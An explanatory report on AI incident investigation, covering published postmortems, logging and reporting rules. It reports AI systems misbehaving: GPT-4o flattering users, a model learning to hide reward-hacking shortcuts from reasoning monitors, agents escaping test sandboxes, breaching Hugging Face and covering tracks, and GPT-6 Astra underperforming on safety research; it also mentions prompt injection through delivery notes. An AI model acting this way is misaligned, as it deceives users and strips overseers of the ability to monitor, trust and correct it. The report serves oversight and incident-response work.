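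The fraud firm could let a language model search its logs, draft the timeline and suggest rival causes, then have its engineers run the replays. The model should have read-only access and no way to send data outside the firm, because the logs include delivery notes that fraudsters wrote, which could contain a prompt injection.

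## What have published investigations of AI failures found?

The fraud firm can replay payments on frozen copies of its own model. When a large AI service fails, only the developer can run this kind of test, so outsiders depend heavily on the developer's account of the causes. Some of these accounts are detailed enough to compare.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

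The first was a routing fault that sent some ordinary requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. The second was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. This error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that almost never belonged in the answer, so an English reply might contain a Thai word. The third was a fault in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip.

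| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | The routing fault begins, affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests |
| 25–26 August | The wrong setting and new token-selection code go live |
| 29 August | A routine change in how requests are spread across servers worsens the routing fault, and complaints jump |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the wrong setting |
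| 4 September | Anthropic fixes the routing and withdraws the new token-selection code from Claude Haiku 3.5 |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws that code from Claude Opus 3 too |

On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low error rate can affect that many people. At a steady 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of at least one error. In practice, the errors clustered because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

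The compiler fault was especially hard to diagnose. Before a language model picks its next token, the software finds the most likely candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits for speed, and the resulting mismatch in rounding caused the fault. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4012, which the 16-bit format rounds to 0.4004. If one step sets the minimum at 0.4012 and another compares 0.4004 with it, the software discards the token.

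In August 2025, Anthropic corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong ones for some batch sizes and model configurations. A reviewer could reasonably have approved the new code, since it fixed a real error. Testing was also difficult because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

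Anthropic's release checks included benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Anthropic also limits how and when staff can read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

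The company switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, added a test for unexpected characters, and developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which can catch a routing fault without anyone reading a customer's conversation. It promised privacy-preserving tools for debugging faults that users report.

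Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code from that model as a precaution.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

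The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's *system prompt* late that night, updating the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) called that post "relatively thin" but compared its follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage.

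The second account describes how several changes may have combined. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

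As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on each signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% main, 30% first new signal | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 70% main, 30% second new signal | 0.71 | 0.69 |
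| 40% main, 30% each new signal | 0.62 | 0.78 |

A team that tested each new signal separately would approve both, because the honest answer still scores higher when only one is added, but training with both signals favours flattery.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Its other evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Like the fraud firm's release test, that trial wasn't independent of the training data. OpenAI's measures in such trials included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward signal came from the same kind of feedback.

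Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It is hard to judge how clear the warning was without knowing how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless.

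OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

OpenAI's explanation of the training fault is less certain than Anthropic's of the routing fault. OpenAI called it an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Retraining the model without each change in turn would test the explanation better, but the account includes no such results.

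### An unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began making false claims about violence against white people in South Africa. By the next day, it appeared to be working normally.

xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, without authorisation. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a code-review process for prompt changes, but the person had got around it.

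This was a failure of change control, the rules about who may alter a live system and who must approve the change. A system prompt is ordinary text, so changing it doesn't require retraining the model and takes effect quickly. The review process existed but evidently didn't prevent an unreviewed prompt from reaching the live service.

xAI did not name the employee or explain how they had bypassed the review. Blaming one person also leaves the more useful question open, since The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had attributed an incident in February to an unauthorised prompt change too. Whatever xAI did after February did not stop it happening again. The full effect of the May edit was also unclear at first. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible.

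The company promised further checks on employees' changes and published Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could review them. According to Newsday, the published instructions told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. Outsiders can criticise the published text, but they can't tell from it whether the live service is using the same text. The serving program would have to check that by comparing the prompt it loads with the approved version, as the fraud firm's loader does with its weights.

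### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a training penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a good score without properly doing the task, such as exploiting a gap in a program's tests.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, so a team that watched only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the real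 number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

Google compared this with a similar run that calculated the penalty without using the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, the run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. This presumably also gave Google more freedom to publish it.

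A fault like this can come from very little code. Google has not published the code involved, but a hypothetical version might look like this:

```python
text = episode.reasoning + episode.answer
reward = task_score(episode) - shortcut_penalty(text)
```

The programmer meant `text` to contain only the answer. Ordinary tests would still pass, because the function returns a valid number, gives a lower reward for visible shortcuts and lets training finish without an error. The model also appears to improve on the measure the penalty targets.

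OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had already reported that such penalties can lead models to hide their intent. Thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read a model's reasoning. The accidental penalty shows that code also has to enforce such a policy.

Anthropic has made a similar mistake on production models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses the company's disclosure that about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview had exposed the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, to its reward function. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate error of the same kind had affected under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6.

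Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests checking 100 random inputs to the reward function by hand. If 8% are faulty, the chance that all 100 look normal is

$$0.92^{100} \approx 0.0002$$

or about one in 4,000. For a fault in 0.01% of samples, however, the same check would have only a 1% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 samples.

Redwood's other suggestion works better at that scale. A program changes the reasoning in a recorded episode, leaves everything else alone and calculates the reward again:

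```python
changed = replace(episode, reasoning="unrelated text")
assert reward(changed) == reward(episode)
```

If the reward changes, the reasoning has affected it. When the reward is partly random, the test needs repeated runs and a comparison with the normal variation. Redwood guesses that building a process to catch most such faults would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

It is less clear how much damage Anthropic's errors did. Redwood thinks the errors make the model's reasoning less trustworthy, but its author suspects that other parts of training do more to limit how much Claude writes down. Redwood also notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning when it assessed the model's risks.

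### Agents that broke out of their test environments

Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test, hacked into Hugging Face's systems and tried to cover their tracks. Bensinger adds that similar incidents had occurred at Anthropic.

A second OpenAI incident has a clearer timeline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a flaw in its network restrictions, although it was supposed to be offline. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the breach.

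The monitor raised an alert, but the agent was not shut down until more than two hours later. An investigation therefore has to explain the slow response as well as the network flaw. Earlier that month, OpenAI had told two members of Congress that it was developing automated shutdown capabilities. After the September breach, it halted training, evaluations and tool use with its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

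OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The failures showed that OpenAI's release tests did not cover everything a persistent agent might do. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access.

### Where did the causes lie?

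The table counts each main cause or contributing factor once. It uses the September breach rather than the July one because the public account of the July breach gives few details of how it happened.

| Case | Ordinary code or configuration | Data or training | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Routing, server setting, compiler | | Relying too heavily on noisy evaluations |
| GPT-4o | | Combined training changes | Releasing the update despite testers' unease |
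| Grok | A review step that staff could bypass | | An employee's unauthorised edit |
| Google's training run | A penalty applied to the wrong text | | |
| OpenAI's September breach | A flaw in network restrictions | An agent that worked around its limits | |

In total, six causes were in ordinary code or configuration, two in data or training, and three in decisions. These totals depend partly on judgement. Google's fault was probably in code but did its harm through training, and counting it under data or training instead would change the first two totals to five and three.

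No case in the table involved poisoned data, a copied model or an adversarial example. This doesn't show that such attacks are rare, because a poisoned model can pass its usual tests and a company that discovers an attack may prefer not to publicise it. But a team that concentrated only on these attacks would have missed most of the causes in the table. The LiteLLM compromise in March also began with ordinary weaknesses in a build system.

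Causes in ordinary code may also be overrepresented because they are easier to confirm. Anthropic could reverse a server setting and see whether the strange characters disappeared. Training faults are harder to isolate. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, in November 2026 OpenAI could not establish exactly why GPT-6 Astra did less work on tasks framed as safety research, although it suspected a grader and a dataset.

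### Companies choose which failures to explain

Users noticed the problems with Claude, GPT-4o and Grok before the companies explained them. A developer gains less by staying silent about a failure that users can already see. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't normally publish this much technical detail about its infrastructure. Failures that nobody outside the company noticed are probably much less likely to be explained publicly, so these cases can't show how often each type of cause occurs.

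A company also chooses which causes to emphasise. xAI's explanation centred on one employee's misconduct, whereas OpenAI criticised its own decision to release the GPT-4o update. Outsiders can check parts of some accounts, as Redwood did with Anthropic's disclosures, but they rarely have the logs or weights needed to test a competing explanation.

Public incident databases partly correct for this by including failures that developers never explained. Researchers can use them to find recurring harms, compare the kinds of systems involved and collect cases for new tests. The databases are much less useful for finding causes because they depend heavily on news coverage, and journalists can usually see what a system did but not its training data or source code. For example, an entry based on users' complaints in August 2025 could have recorded that Claude's answers were worse, but not that three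 faults were responsible. Google's small training run would probably not have appeared in a database.

The numbers in a database can also be misleading. Suppose 500 failures are server faults and 500 are chatbots saying something offensive. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second reach the news, a database built from news reports will contain 5 server faults and 100 offensive answers. Offensive answers would then make up about 95% of the entries but only half of the failures. A rise in entries from one year to the next might come from more failures, more users or more press attention.

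Totals also depend on how incidents are counted, and there is no settled rule for this. The unauthorised edits to Grok in February and May could count as one incident or two. So could Claude's overlapping faults, which looked like a single decline in quality until Anthropic distinguished them.

A study can still sort database entries by apparent cause, but it should keep "unknown" as a category and record who supplied each explanation.

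## What must be recorded and reported after an AI incident, and how do the findings change the code?

The fraud firm could tell poisoned reports from new fraud methods only because it had kept April's weights, May's code and the reports. It had to save these before it knew there would be an inquiry.

| Record | Example at the fraud firm | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | A \$250 payment and its score of 0.38 | Replay the case |
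| Tool calls | The assistant's refund request and the payment system's reply | Tell a bad decision from a broken tool |
| Versions | Hashes of the weights, system prompt, code, libraries and training snapshot | Rebuild the system as it was |
| Settings and random state | The cut-off, the seed and the position in its sequence | Reproduce a random choice |
| Permissions | Which accounts could issue refunds that day | See whether a limit was missing or someone got around it |
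| Approvals | Who cut the quarantine to 14 days, and why | Explain why a safeguard was weak |

The records in the last row are the easiest to lose, because the reasons for a decision are often in emails and meetings instead of logs. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping such records, including documented safeguards and the ways staff raise problems, alongside the technical ones.

Every answer should also include a request number that a customer can quote in a complaint. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Without a request number, the firm may not be able to find the payment a shop is complaining about.

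### How long to keep records, and who may read them

Records must be kept long enough to investigate the problems that take longest to discover. Suppose a false report arrives on 2 January, leaves the 60-day quarantine on 3 March and enters the training run on 1 April. The resulting model approves a payment on a stolen card on 30 April, and the cardholder has 120 days to dispute the charge. The dispute could arrive as late as 28 August, 238 days after the false report. The EU AI Act requires the automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which would be too short here.

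Keeping everything for a year would solve that problem but create a large store of people's purchases and addresses, so the firm can instead set different retention periods for different records. Version hashes and approvals contain little personal data, so it can keep them for years. It can encrypt payment details and delete them after nine months, except for records needed for an open investigation. Engineers should need a case number and a second person's approval to read payment details, and the system should log each access.

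Replacing names with codes protects data less than it seems to. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Hashing is no better for values that are easy to guess. A payment of up to \$50,000 has only five million possible amounts in cents, so a laptop can hash them all in seconds and look for a match. A *keyed hash*, which mixes in a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this unless the attacker also gets the secret.

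There is no way to avoid the trade-off completely, as Anthropic found when it investigated the faults in Claude.

### Protecting the logs

An attacker who can't reach the payment database may find the same details in the logs, along with any passwords or access keys the program recorded there. The logging code should therefore remove credentials before it writes anything. If someone steals personal data from the logs, EU data-protection law generally gives the firm 72 hours to tell the regulator.

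An attacker may also want to change the logs. Here are two lines from a plain-text log:

```
2026-04-30 14:02 payment=8841 note=leave at side door
2026-04-30 14:03 reviewer=ana batch=512 approved=yes
```

Ana did not give the approval on the second line. The fraudster typed it into the delivery note after a line break. If the program writes each record as JSON, it stores the line break as the characters `\n` and the false approval stays part of the note, just as a parameterised query keeps input from becoming part of the command.

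To expose later changes, the program can link the records by storing a hash with each one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the new record, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash stored with the previous record, and $H$ is the hash function. Anyone who alters record 500 has to recalculate every hash after it. If the firm sends the latest hash to an outside organisation each night, the recalculated chain won't match the hash held there. The chain can't show that a record was true when the program wrote it.

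### Which reporting duties apply in December 2026?

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Start date in dispute |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the largest general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force |
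| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules covers the fraud firm's classifier. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use but exempts the detection of financial fraud, and the other rules apply to much larger models. But suppose the firm also sells a credit-scoring model to lenders.

The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page gives a provider at most two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement of people's rights. It allows up to 10 days for a death and up to 15 for other serious incidents, such as a credit model that breaches fundamental rights. These periods start when the provider or, where applicable, the *deployer* (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete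 report first. A lender that discovers a problem with its credit model must tell the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

Fifteen days is a short time to find a cause. In 2025, Anthropic needed about two weeks of investigation to identify the faults in Claude.

Sources disagree about when Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which covers incident reporting, starts to apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so the *Article 73* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act,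 gives its start as August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, applies the two later dates to incident reporting as well. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted reporting among the rules that lawmakers planned to delay.

The wording supports the earlier date, but the later dates make more sense in practice. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which sets the rules for which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to say who has to report. The amending law's explanation of the separate timetable for machinery (available on EUR-Lex) also groups Article 73 with the postponed requirements. Still, a regulator could insist on the literal text, so the firm would be wise to report a serious failure of its credit model now.

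The guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. The Commission released it on 26 September 2025 with a consultation notice, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after May 2026, reported that none had appeared, and Latvijas Banka still listed a draft after the July amendments. Spain's AI agency has published its own reporting guide, which Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* describes.

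**General-purpose models.** Reporting duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025, and the EU did not delay them, according to the National Law Review. A year later, according to The Next Web, the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, with a unit of 36 people to do the work.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, and developers who sign it must do a root-cause analysis after an incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

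California's SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which New York's amended law defines in the same way. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. Tampering with or stealing a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The EU code, however, covers the theft of a frontier model's weights even if no one is hurt.

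The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

### Investigate a copy

Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The text doesn't require the provider to wait for permission.

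This rule affects deployment code, because an emergency fix destroys the evidence if each release overwrites the previous weights file. Keeping each release in its own read-only folder lets the firm send customers back to April's model in seconds and leave May's untouched. Engineers can then retrain, patch and test on copies.

### What should a report contain about causes?

Regulators ask for causes without explaining how to establish them. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's template covers what went wrong with the system and the likely cause, and leaves definite root causes for the final report. The OECD's proposed form is more detailed, with questions about whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and categories such as human error and intentional misuse. But a provider can fill in either form without replaying any cases. For example, "poisoned training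 data" would be an acceptable entry from the fraud firm, even though it would leave out the new fraud methods.

In the template, an incident's end date could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes an incident involves one system and has one cause. In their example, pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to each other and pushed prices up without any explicit agreement. Each seller could truthfully report that its own system had worked as designed.

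Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two of the main public AI incident databases using 2024 data and found only six fields in common, none of which recorded a cause.

People also disagree about whether developers should report near misses, which the EU's definition leaves out. Some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss. Their best argument is that small events can add up to a serious problem that nobody could spot from a single report. But each report takes time to write and read. If 15 developers each sent the AI Office 50 near misses a week, its 36 staff would have about 21 each to assess every week. A narrower duty, covering only cases where a safeguard failed and luck prevented the harm, might keep most of the benefit.

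OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' July breach of Hugging Face, according to Bastians and Herbosch (2026) in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. They argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If OpenAI had stopped the agents after they escaped from their test but before they reached another company, the same weakness might have caused no harm that the law recognises, and OpenAI might not have had to report it.

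### From a finding to a rule and a test

NIST's development framework has three tasks for what happens after a team finds a cause, and they work well for models.

Under RV.3.2, teams should look for patterns in causes over time. For example, neither the fraud firm's release test nor OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o was independent of the training data. A team is more likely to notice such a pattern if it files each finding under a short description of the cause, such as "check not independent", instead of the name of the product that failed.

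Under RV.3.3, the team searches for the same fault elsewhere. The firm should check every program that treats a shop's report as the truth, including the test for its second classifier. Sometimes a text search is enough. After the Llama Stack flaw became public, other projects could have searched their own code for `recv_pyobj`.

RV.3.4 covers changes to the development process. To prevent another misunderstanding over the quarantine, the firm could require a reviewer to approve any change to its length.

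The finding about the release test can become a coding rule: *release tests use only payments that are absent from the training data, with labels from bank records*. A bank can't confirm that a payment was honest, so the firm counts one as honest if no dispute arrives within 120 days. Two automated tests enforce the rule:

```python
def test_release_set_is_independent():
    train = load_manifest("training")
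    release = load_manifest("release")
    assert len(release.rows) >= 1000
    assert all(r.label_source == "bank" for r in release.rows)
    assert not (train.payment_ids & release.payment_ids)

def test_gate_on_known_models():
    assert release_gate(frozen("april"), MAY_PAYMENTS).approved
    assert not release_gate(frozen("may"), MAY_PAYMENTS).approved
```

The first test checks the size of the release set because Python's `all` returns true for an empty list, which would let an empty file pass. The second test uses evidence from the incident. April's model caught 78% of the frauds in the May sample and May's caught 60%, so a minimum of 70% separates them. The test needs both models because a gate that rejected every model would pass if the firm tried only May's. `MAY_PAYMENTS` must also include honest payments, as the investigators' replays did.

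### Why a model flaw is hard to number

If the fault is in shared software, other users need to know about it. A CVE number lets them track a particular flaw, and a CWE number identifies the type of weakness. The PyTorch loading flaw, for example, is CVE-2025-32434, a case of CWE-502, the deserialization of untrusted data. A scanner can find it by comparing version numbers, and updating PyTorch removes it.

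CVE numbers largely determine which flaws get fixed. Spring and colleagues explain that when US government rules refer to "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take this to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number. In a 2020 thought experiment, they therefore considered what would happen if machine-learning flaws got CVE numbers too. They traced the process from discovery to response, first for algorithms and then for trained models, and thought the numbers could help researchers and security teams communicate.

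CVE-2004-2761, which covers a weakness in the old hash function MD5, was a precedent for giving an algorithm a CVE number. But programmers could replace MD5 with a better function, whereas gradient descent had no known secure substitute. A CVE number for gradient descent's weakness to adversarial examples would apply to nearly every modern model, so scanners would flag almost all of them, and no update would clear the alert.

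A number for one trained model is hard to apply to modified copies of it. Suppose the fraud firm had published its May classifier and other companies had fine-tuned it. Changing a single weight changes the file's hash, and each company would probably give its version a new name, so a scanner would not recognise the copies. Some copies might no longer have the flaw, and only testing could show which.

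The two programmes now cover AI products better than they cover models. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is listed as CVE-2025-32711. MITRE's list of weaknesses includes failing to check a generative model's output (CWE-1426), failing to separate untrusted text from a model's instructions (CWE-1427) and handling adversarial inputs badly (CWE-1039). The first two mostly describe the program around a model, which a developer can change. Neither programme records which models were derived from which, so a team that wants to know whether it uses a model derived from a flawed one has to record the hash of each model's parent itself.
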